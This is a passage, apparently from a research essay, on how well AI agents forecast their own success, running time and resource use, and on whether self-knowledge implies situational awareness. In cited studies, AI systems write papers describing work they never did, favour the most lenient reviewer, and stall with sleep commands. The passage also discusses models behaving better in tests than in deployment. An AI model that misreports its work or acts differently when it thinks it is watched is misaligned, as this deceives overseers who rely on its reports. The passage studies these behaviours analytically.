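In the third row, the agent succeeds on all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, for an average of 57%. If it reports 99% confidence at every step, its step confidence is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the step confidences gives a 37% chance of success for every task. To forecast well, the agent has to know whether a task is easy or hard.

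If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of success is 61%. When mistakes come in runs of five, a run begins at about 0.2% of steps, so most jobs contain no mistakes. In the second row, the average error rate gives the right forecast, but an agent that judged itself by its first few steps would expect a 61% chance of success.

Besides its average reliability, the agent needs to know how often it corrects its mistakes, whether those mistakes cluster, and whether it performs worse as its history grows.

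Clustering can be large in practice. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, and on eight attempts in a row 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. GPT-4o must have been nearly certain to succeed at some tasks and likely to fail at others.

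### Failure rates and task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how agents' success declines as tasks get longer, where length is the time a person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

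S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts that it would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate for 80% success was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

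In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of k for performers who all have a half-life of one hour.

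| | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

The choice of curve matters most when a task requires very high reliability. With a one-hour half-life, an agent would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about 52 seconds if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds if k were 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a task length at 99% reliability about twenty times greater than his. An agent could therefore know its half-life precisely and still have little idea which tasks it could complete 99% of the time.

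Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling failure rate even if the rate is constant within each task, so the fall doesn't have to mean that agents become more reliable as they work. Take the agent in the earlier table that makes no mistakes on half of its tasks. If tests confirm that its first 50 of 100 steps are right, the chance that it has an easy task rises from 50% to 73%, and its chance of finishing rises to 83%. The agent has learned that its task is probably easy, but it is no more reliable than it was at the start.

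### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models stay equally accurate on a task that never gets harder. They gave each model a long list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number. The model then received one word per turn and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3 32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by the end of 15 turns.

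A wrong total at turn 10 would normally make every later total wrong too, so Sinha and colleagues scored each addition on its own, whether or not the previous total was correct. Accuracy still fell as the turns went by.

To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history. Very large models largely overcame the effect of length but not the effect of seeing their own errors, possibly because they continue the pattern in front of them, including its mistakes.

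The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the history also helped the models that couldn't reason first.

An agent's reliability therefore depends on its settings and on what it has already done. Testing an agent on fresh tasks measures its reliability before it has made any mistakes, and it may do worse after one. Most current agents reason before acting, so this effect may now be small for them.

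Trimming an agent's history can also make it less likely to succeed. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine mostly older models artificial tasks such as keeping several account balances. Their average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. When Mittal limited the history available to the models, success declined faster as runs got longer. Old text contains both mistakes and information the agent still needs, so the effect of removing it probably depends on which matters more for the task.

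Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. The average success rate fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on those that take two hours or more. They conclude that success falls faster than it would if each step succeeded or failed independently, because an agent that becomes confused tends to stay confused.

Their evidence for this is weak. Staying confused after a first mistake can't make the first mistake more likely, so it lowers success only if the agent would otherwise have recovered. Their prediction also assumes that long tasks have about four times as many steps as short ones. Qwen3 30B did worse than this predicts, at 22% instead of 33%, but under the same assumption, eight of the ten models did better than predicted.

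The number of steps in a task is hard to infer from how long the task takes a person. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average share of the work completed correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. An agent that knew only its average decline across both kinds of task would therefore mispredict its performance on each.

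AI systems also fail in different ways on long tasks than on short ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that in more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude models, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate as tasks got longer. A system's record on short repairs would therefore contain few examples of the mistakes most likely to ruin a long repair.

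### Forecasts for 100 programming tasks

An agent can directly estimate how likely a whole task is to succeed, without combining forecasts for each step. Kaddour and colleagues tested how well agents do this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change about four files on average. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the first copy's chance of success. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

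| Model | True success rate | In advance | After the fact | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All of the estimates were far too high. A performance record containing only a model's true success rate would have been more useful than the model's judgment of each task. An agent that always gave that rate would have had a better (lower) Brier score than any of the estimates: 0.23 against 0.31 at best for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 against 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.20 against 0.26 for Claude.

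In all three models, estimates made before the task separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, even though the copy estimating in advance hadn't seen a patch. The difference could easily be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 in advance and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. If the difference is real, a plausible reason is that a neat patch reassures the reviewer. Before one task, a model gave itself a 45% chance of success because it expected the exact name of a Chromium browser setting to be hard to find. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

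Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made the estimates more realistic. For example, one patch that failed was a one-line fix that added a field to a search. The reviewer first gave it an 85% chance of success. When told to look for bugs, it noticed that another part of the program would leave the field out of the results, and it lowered its estimate to 25%.

Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that didn't, so it didn't help the model tell them apart. Recalibrating the model's ordinary estimates against actual results corrected its overconfidence much more effectively. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed patches than for working ones, but with only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

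The models were overconfident about other models' patches as well as their own, so favouritism alone does not seem to explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks.

### Confidence in the middle of a task

An agent working on a long task gathers evidence about its chances of success, so its estimates should improve as it works. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of programming problems. They gave each of ten models up to 70 tool calls per task and asked for a new estimate after every call.

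The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and slowly on those they eventually failed, so their AUROC improved at first and then fell below its starting value. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after the first call. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

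Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The other two models' estimates also fell. These lower estimates were hardly more informative than the Sonnet models' optimism, because confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

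Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **Who made the estimate.** In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent doing the work rated its own chances, with its earlier estimates still in view. In the other, a separate copy of the model read the transcript. An agent may stick to a plan it has chosen and to figures it has already given, while a fresh reader has no earlier figures to match.
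- **What the instructions emphasised.** Kaddour and colleagues asked the reader to look for signs of confusion. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that its budget of 70 calls was larger than the task strictly required.
- **When the estimate came.** Kaddour and colleagues' reader always saw unfinished work. Barkan and colleagues averaged over all the tasks at each call, and once an agent had submitted its work, they carried its last estimate forward. Their later averages therefore include more and more finished tasks.
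- **Which tasks and models they used.** Harder tasks give an agent more visible setbacks, and Opus 4.5 may differ from the Sonnet models.

The timing of the estimate may matter a great deal. A copy of Opus 4.5 put the chance of success at 17% on average after reading three quarters of a run, but at 61% after seeing the finished patch, although the true success rate was the same both times. The copy could have been rating how complete the work looked more than how likely it was to succeed.

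Researchers could separate these explanations by stopping an agent at the same point in each run and giving the transcript to a fresh copy, then asking both for an estimate with identical instructions. If the agent were more confident than its copy, doing the work would be part of the cause. A different model should also read the transcripts, to test whether the copy has any privileged access.

### Newer agents reviewing their own work

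More recent agents still have trouble judging long pieces of work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which two agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The paper's human authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

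The agents had reviewed their own drafts many times. In ten rounds of self-review on one paper, they never recommended acceptance, but they mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. The agents' reviews had found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents largely failed to fix them. When outside reviewing tools disagreed, the agents gave the most weight to the most lenient one. Their monitoring was therefore useful, though too lenient, and their control was worse.

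Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on a larger test at Carnegie Mellon University, in which nine systems worked on 15 open scientific problems. Of the 135 papers they produced, 114 failed a research integrity check. In most cases, the systems described work they hadn't done, and some of their figures contradicted their own logs. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers without violations, more than any other system, but it also judged the papers. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality about two thirds of the time.

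Neither test asked for probabilities, so neither measured calibration. But they suggest one reason an agent's confidence after finishing a task could be poorly calibrated. If the agent judges a long job by rereading its summary, and the summary describes tests it never ran, its confidence will be too high even if it reasons perfectly from what it reads. The log would be a better basis for that judgment than the summary.

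### Predicting success from the current state

A predictor trained on past outcomes, which needs no description of the agent, can also make forecasts partway through a long task. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent will receive from its current state onwards. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the value is a probability:

V(s) = P(agent succeeds | current state s)

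To train a value function for the coding agent, its developer could save the state, including the files, test results and transcript, at many points during many past repairs. The developer would label each saved state with the eventual result of that repair, then train a network to predict the label.

A value function could predict success without multiplying the confidences for each step. Suppose an agent on the right track has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step, and an agent on the wrong track has a 10% chance of getting back. The job succeeds if the agent is on the right track at the end. With ten steps left, its chance of success is 94% if it is now on the right track and 63% if it isn't. With one step left, the figures are 99% and 10%. The network could learn all four figures from past results, provided that something in the state, such as a failing test, shows which track the agent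 is on. The agent's recovery rate would affect every prediction without being represented as a separate fact. The same would be true of any tendency to make mistakes in clusters or to perform worse as its history grows.

The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study made poor estimates, but they relied on instructions alone and had no training on outcomes, so their results aren't evidence against this method. Kaddour and colleagues also cite work on mathematical reasoning in which feedback on each step trained better verifiers than feedback on final answers alone. A value function should work well when the agent, its tools and the length of its tasks stay roughly the same, and when problems produce visible signs.

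The value function should fail when the agent changes in a way that the state doesn't show, like the predictor that didn't register M's loss of internet access. Suppose the coding agent repairs half of its mistakes by running tests, and its developer then withdraws permission to run them. Its chance of completing a 100-step job falls from 61% to 37%, but the old value function will still predict 61% at the start because the files and the request look the same.

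The value function can also miss some errors because the agent misunderstood the request. If the agent writes tests that fit its misunderstanding, every test will pass, and the value function can then give only the average success rate of jobs that seem to be going equally well. An explicit self-model wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding either, though a record of misreading vague requests would give the agent a reason to ask the developer before it starts.

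Long tasks also provide few outcomes to learn from. A six-day research project yields one result, so even if the developer saves thousands of states along the way, they all carry the same label. If a value function is trained on 100-step repairs, its training data will include no states from step 800 of a longer repair and no failures that appear only at that length.

An agent facing its first 1,000-step job has to estimate its chance of success from what it knows about shorter jobs. If its rate of unrepaired mistakes stays at 0.5% per step, its chance of finishing without one is below 1%. But if the developer can divide the job into ten 100-step parts and reliably check each one, the agent has a 61% chance of passing each check. Repeating the parts that fail would bring the total to about 1,650 steps on average. If the agent gets less accurate as its history grows, it should also start each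 part with a fresh context containing only what that part requires.

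## Estimating one's own running time

Even if the coding agent knew that its 1,000-step job would take about 1,650 steps with repeats, it couldn't tell the developer when the job would be done without knowing how long a step takes. Running time is a useful test case because the agent has no internal record of some of what it needs to know.

### Tokens and seconds

An agent spends its time writing tokens and waiting for tools. Roughly,

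running time = tokens written × seconds per token + time spent waiting for tools

The time a model takes to generate each token depends on the hardware and how busy it is. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds over the internet and 20 seconds on a home computer. Some companies also offer the same model at more than one speed.

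Given the same text, a network computes essentially the same activations on a fast machine as on a slow one. A probe could recover the machine's speed from them only if the text contained a clue, such as a timestamp. Without such a clue, we can rule out a signal for speed in advance, whereas researchers have to look for signals of missing facts or weak skills to find out whether they exist.

The number of tokens is different, because it depends on what the model writes. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict the length of a model's answer from its activations at the end of the question. For Llama 3.1 8B on school arithmetic problems, the average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. Repeated answers to the same problem differed by 30 to 35 tokens on average, so even the best possible predictor would have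 made sizeable errors. Activations also carry information about the number of tokens already written. *LARFT* (2026) found that activations at the end of an answer reveal its length as early as the network's second layer.

Models may be unable to report this information. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. The estimates were only weakly related to the true lengths, while probes on the same models predicted the lengths much better. Merzouk and colleagues lengthened or shortened answers by altering activations along the direction their probe had found, but they point out that this doesn't show that an unaltered model uses that direction.

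### Substitutes for an internal clock

An agent can get the time from a clock tool or from timestamps in its logs. Without either, it can estimate a task's length from descriptions in its training text of how long people take, or from facts about AI systems. For example, suppose an agent is repairing a program. If it writes 80 tokens per second and expects to write 12,000, the writing will take 150 seconds. If the program's tests take another five minutes, the whole repair should take seven and a half minutes.

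Models can do this kind of reasoning when they have the inputs. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six models pairs of conversations, told them that generation speed was constant, and asked which response had taken longer. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when they also saw the token counts. The result shows that models understand how length relates to time. It doesn't show that they know their own speed, because any reader could make the same comparison.

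### Estimates six times too long

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a haiku, and then timed the models on those tasks.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ true time | Correlation with true time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

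The two smaller models had medians closer to 1, but their estimates had no significant relation to the true times.

Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer. This should be easier, because if both tasks run at the same number of seconds per token, only the number of tokens matters. The models were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs. Garikaparthi then picked 11 counter-intuitive pairs in which the task with the harder label finished sooner. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables took 20.3. GPT-5 ordered only 2 of the 11 correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by guessing.

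Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by how hard a task sounds. That is plausible, but the test exaggerates the problem. Its pairs were chosen to defeat any rule based on difficulty, so such a rule would fail on them however well it works elsewhere. In four of the 11 pairs, the two times also differed by less than a second. The comparison didn't require an internal clock, so the lack of one can't explain the mistakes. They look more like the failure that Dong and colleagues found, in which a model can't report how much it is about to write.

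### Borrowed human durations

GPT-5's long estimates suggest that models answer with the time a person would need. Their training data includes a great deal about how long people take to write code and very little about how long a particular model takes on particular hardware. GPT-5's estimates became more accurate when Garikaparthi set it to reason for longer, and at the highest setting the median overestimate fell to 3.8 times, largely because the tasks took longer.

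Some models allow for being faster than people when they estimate their own running time, instead of simply repeating human durations. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long.

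However, the allowance depended on the size of the task. The models predicted that they would be about ten times faster than a person on long tasks, but no faster on short ones. Most of Garikaparthi's tasks took less than a minute and a half, so GPT-5 may have given something close to a human duration for them, though this is a guess because GPT-5 wasn't in the preliminary study. A model could produce such estimates by dividing a human duration by a rough factor for AI systems, without any information about its own speed.

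Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found the opposite bias in agents' forecasts of their token use. All the coding models they tested underestimated how many tokens they would use, and the forecasts correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. An agent that predicted half its actual token use and three times its actual running time would be overestimating its seconds per token by a factor of six. The two biases come from different studies, and most of the tokens that Bai and colleagues counted were earlier text that the agent reread at each call. Still, the contrast suggests that agents don't estimate time by multiplying their expected token use by seconds per token.

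### Predicting, following and recalling a duration

AgentTime tests three newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects. Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. All three could check a clock while they worked.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents can follow a duration by telling them to work on each task for a set time, from a minute to 60 hours. They tested prediction by asking the agents how long each task would take and comparing the answer with the length of a separate run that had no time limit. A typical miss of 2 in the table means the result was usually about twice or half what it should have been.

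| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following: runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Following: typical miss | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Predicting: typical miss | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Predicting: share of forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Predicting: average forecast ÷ true time | 1.3 | 3 | 1.4 |

Astra was by far the best at keeping to a given duration but no better than Fable at predicting how long it would run. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, although their median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. The forecasts therefore seem to reflect the tasks more than the agent doing them.

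The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the true times, so the agents could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove its average bias. A similar correction would help Fable and Astra much less, because most of their error varied from task to task.

A model's average estimate can also be right by luck. In an earlier study in the same paper, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict that rebuilding a program would take about an hour and a half, whichever program it was. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes.

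To test recall, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long they had spent on 23 finished tasks. When the agents could see timestamps, Sol's typical miss was 1.07. Without time cues, it rose to 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. The researchers removed the agents' hidden reasoning along with the time cues, so the agents also lost evidence of how much they had written. This probably mattered most on exam questions, where agents spend much of their time reasoning. When those questions were excluded, the typical misses without time cues were between 1.4 and 2.0. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers without time cues, which may have been the most sensible reply.

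The agents showed little sign of remembering anything an outsider couldn't work out from the transcript. In a preliminary study, the number of events in a transcript correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own recollections correlated slightly less well, at 0.86 and 0.48.

### Keeping to time with a clock

An agent with a clock can work for a set time without knowing its own speed. It notes the time when it starts, checks the clock after each step, and stops when the time is up. Its error will be about the length of the last step, even if it can't predict how long a step will take.

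This explains how Astra could follow durations much better than it predicted them. An agent can also use up time without working. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish and then issued a sleep command.

Fable had a clock too, but it often checked it too late. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. The reason it gave was "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window you asked for". It answered after 15 minutes. That run used Codex, and Fable behaved similarly in Claude Code. An agent that knew it couldn't sense time passing would have a reason to check the clock before it started thinking. But the developer could also solve the problem with a program that puts the start time in the prompt and interrupts the agent when its time is up.

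### Estimating what remains

An agent can know exactly how much it has used and still misjudge how much more it will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working in four environments, including programming and managing a simulated warehouse. They replayed each run up to a given turn, told the model what it had used so far, and asked it either to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or to say that success was impossible. The resources were tokens in three of the environments, and money, simulated weeks and storage space in the warehouse.

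In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Their predicted ranges contained the true figure at most about half the time. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Although these warnings came late, stopping whenever a model output "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

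A performance record can improve such forecasts without any self-model. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained an outside predictor of token use on records of past runs and compared it with four other methods, including the agents' own estimates. For GPT-5.4 on programming tasks, the average errors were:

| | Outside predictor | Agent's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 144,000 tokens | 152,000 tokens |
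| During the run | 80,000 tokens | 126,000 tokens |

Across six models and four sets of tasks, the predictor was on average slightly less accurate than the best alternative before a run started, but its error was 28% lower once the run was under way. Past runs seem to help most in interpreting how the current run is going.

### An instrument, a record or a self-model

An agent needs only a clock and a start time to follow or recall a duration. For forecasting familiar work, Garikaparthi recommends keeping a log of how long each type of task has taken. If the log shows that file-handling repairs take ten minutes on average, that figure already reflects the speed at which the developer runs the model. The agent therefore doesn't have to represent its own speed, just as the people in Perry's Z-land needed no idea of Z-land.

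The log becomes misleading when the agent's speed changes. If a ten-minute repair consists of six minutes of writing and four of running tests, and the developer switches to a mode that writes twice as fast, the repair will take seven minutes, but the log will still show ten. An agent could calculate the new time before its first repair if it knew that it was a language model and that its writing speed had doubled. This knowledge belongs to an AI-specific self-model. The agent can't have learned the new speed from its training data, because the developer chose it afterwards. However, a scheduling program with the same facts could do the calculation for the agent. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave open whether knowing their own speed would improve agents' forecasts.

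An agent with no log would also benefit from knowing that it is an AI system, since the time a human would take is usually a poor starting point for its estimates. But it could soon measure its own speed instead. If it writes 2,000 tokens between two clock readings 25 seconds apart, its speed is 80 tokens per second. This measurement takes less than a minute and needs no one to judge the work, whereas a success rate can take dozens of failures to reflect a change, as it did when M lost its internet access.

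## What an explicit self-model has to contain and where it can be kept

An agent that works out its running time from its writing speed is using a fact that applies to it because it is a language model. Perhaps all good self-assessment leads this way, until the agent knows what it is, how developers trained it and whether it is in a test. That would matter for safety, because a model that recognises a test could behave better during the test than afterwards. The argument has four premises:

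1. To act reliably, an agent needs estimates of its skill at each type of task and of its chance of finishing long ones.
2. To make those estimates, it needs a model of its own performance.
3. To be accurate, that model has to describe an AI system that developers trained and deployed.
4. An agent with such a description has situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including its training, testing and deployment.

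If all four are true, developers can't build an agent that knows its limits without also making it situationally aware.

### Whether reliable agents need estimates

If a test suite caught every faulty repair within a minute, the first premise would be false, because the agent could attempt every job and submit only the repairs that passed. It would not need any estimate of its chances beforehand.

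Few checks are that good, and failed attempts at long jobs waste a lot of time. Suppose the coding agent's next 100 jobs are 60 file-handling faults, of which it fixes 85%, and 40 concurrency bugs, of which it fixes 15%. If it accepts everything and nobody catches its mistakes, it delivers 57 working repairs and 43 faulty ones. If it accepts only the file-handling faults, it delivers 51 working repairs and 9 faulty ones. By using the two success rates to decide which jobs to accept, the agent avoids 34 faulty repairs but also loses 6 working ones.

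So the premise holds for work whose failures are serious or hard to detect. But the developer could have used the same two numbers to assign the jobs, so the agent itself may not need to know them.

### Whether estimates need a self-model

"A model of its own performance" could mean any stored information about success rates. In that case, the predictor that learned from M's past repairs has one, although nothing in it represents M. The second premise is then true, but it doesn't support the third. If the phrase means an explicit self-model, the second premise is false for familiar work, because the predictor handles that work well without one.

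A defender can reply that M would have adjusted at once to losing its internet access if it had had a description of its own situation. For that, the description has to list the conditions under which each success rate was measured, as well as the rate. For example, an entry might record that the agent fixed 3 of 20 concurrency bugs using the current version of the model, with internet access and permission to run tests. If the developer withdraws permission to run tests, the agent can tell which entries to distrust.

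The description also has to identify whose record it is, because of the self-location problem that Perry's shopper faced. The label "this agent" is enough to do this without specifying whether the agent is a person, a team or a program, so the argument now depends on whether an accurate self-model has to include that information.

### Two agents plan the same job

Suppose two agents run on the same language model and have the same tools and skills. The record agent has a table of past results labelled "this agent", and has no idea what kind of thing "this agent" is. The informed agent has the same table and five further facts:

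- It is a language model that reads text as tokens.
- Its context window holds 1 million tokens.
- Its training cutoff is January 2026.
- Its weights don't change between jobs.
- The developer can run several copies of it.

Each has to plan the same job of moving the shipping company's program to a new version of a library and checking five years of records. They plan the familiar parts identically, accepting the file-handling repairs and handing over the concurrency bugs, but they differ on tasks that aren't in the table.

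| New task | What the record agent would expect | What the informed agent can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Read a log of 12 million characters in one pass | Success, as with every shorter log | At about four characters per token, the log is three times too long for the context window |
| Write code for a library version released in June 2026 | Success, as with the previous version | The new version isn't in its training data, so it should read the documentation first |
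| Find the seventh character of each tracking code | Success, as with other simple text tasks | It doesn't read codes one character at a time, so it should write a program to do this |
| Apply on Friday a rule that the developer explains on Monday | Success, as when it applied rules within a single job | It will have forgotten the rule unless it writes it down |
| Have three copies review a patch | Almost no missed faults | The copies may all miss the same faults |

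In the last task, if three reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, all three will miss a given fault only 0.8% of the time, but three copies of one reviewer with identical blind spots will all miss it 20% of the time.

The record agent's expectations are reasonable given the information it has, and a few failures would correct them. The informed agent's advantage is that it can judge these tasks before the first attempt.

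However, none of this requires the concept of an AI system. The developer could add entries to the record agent's table: this agent can take in at most 4 million characters at once, has no information from after January 2026, and keeps nothing between jobs. Having a cutoff date isn't specific to AI systems, since a scientist returning from a winter at a polar station also has a date after which she has heard no news. With these entries and similar ones for the tracking codes and the reviewers, the record agent would plan all five tasks as well as the informed agent does.

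The defender can reply that somebody has to think of each entry in advance. An agent that knows it is a language model can use what it has read about language models to work out limits that nobody listed. This helps in open-ended work, but it can also cause mistakes, because what is true of other models may be false of this one. For example, GPT-OSS 120B gave a cutoff date that belonged to an older OpenAI model.

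The third premise is therefore too strong. Specific facts about the performer correct the forecasts, and an agent can have those facts without knowing that they describe an AI system. Knowing that it is an AI system helps the agent with tasks its developer didn't foresee.

### Whether any task requires knowing about oversight or testing

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes oversight as tracking agents while they work and being able to work out afterwards what caused an incident. None of the five tasks requires the informed agent to know whether anyone is tracking it or whether the job is a test. Its training cutoff is a fact about its training, but the agent can't infer from it what behaviour the training rewarded.

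Oversight does affect some jobs. Suppose a monitoring program blocks every command that deletes records until the developer approves it, which takes a day. An agent that doesn't know this will misjudge how long a job that involves deleting records will take, and perhaps whether it can finish at all. The agent needs to know only the rule and the delay, as a human contractor would, not how the monitor works or when nobody is watching.

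When an agent predicts its own behavior, it can matter whether that behavior will occur in a test or in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models respected warnings in an OpenAI safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). So an agent asked how often it respects warnings could answer better if it knew whether the question was about tests or real use.

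Yet telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance. Telling them what the evaluation measured changed it substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved success rates in opposite directions. This suggests that the agents mainly needed to know what counted as success, which a developer can state in the request without mentioning tests.

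### Measuring the kinds of self-knowledge separately

The fourth premise treats situational awareness as a single thing, so that an agent with some of it has all of it. Researchers have tested its parts separately since at least 2024, when Laine and others released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Wang lists as having about 13,000 questions in seven categories. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts several of its tasks in a larger set of 14,381 test items covering 15 abilities. Four of these abilities are relevant here, and the last three in the table come from the older dataset.

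| Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | Answer an expert-level question, then say in a separate conversation whether it can solve it |
| Limits of its own kind | Answer questions such as whether it needs three meals a day to live |
| Self-recognition | Tell its own continuation of a text from the human original |
| Stage judgement | Say whether a text comes from pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment |

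The coding agent might know which questions it can answer without knowing whether they are part of a test.

The results for 18 models somewhat support this separation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, had the highest knowledge-boundary score, at 66%, but came only 13th on a combined score for stage judgement, causal inference and planning. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on that combined score but seventh on knowledge boundaries. Across models, correlations between pairs of abilities ranged from −0.70 to 0.91, so no single underlying ability explains all the scores. But with so many pairs and only 18 models, some of the extreme values could be due to chance. The combined score is also a poor measure of situational awareness, since a model could do well on it by being good at planning.

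A model can do well on the knowledge-boundary test without knowing which questions it can solve. The score is the share of questions on which the model's "yes" or "no" matches the result, so a model that gets 30% of the questions right could score 70% by always saying "no". Always saying "yes" would give it 30%. Claude 3 Haiku scored 24%, worse than a coin toss, as one would expect if it said "yes" too often on questions it mostly got wrong.

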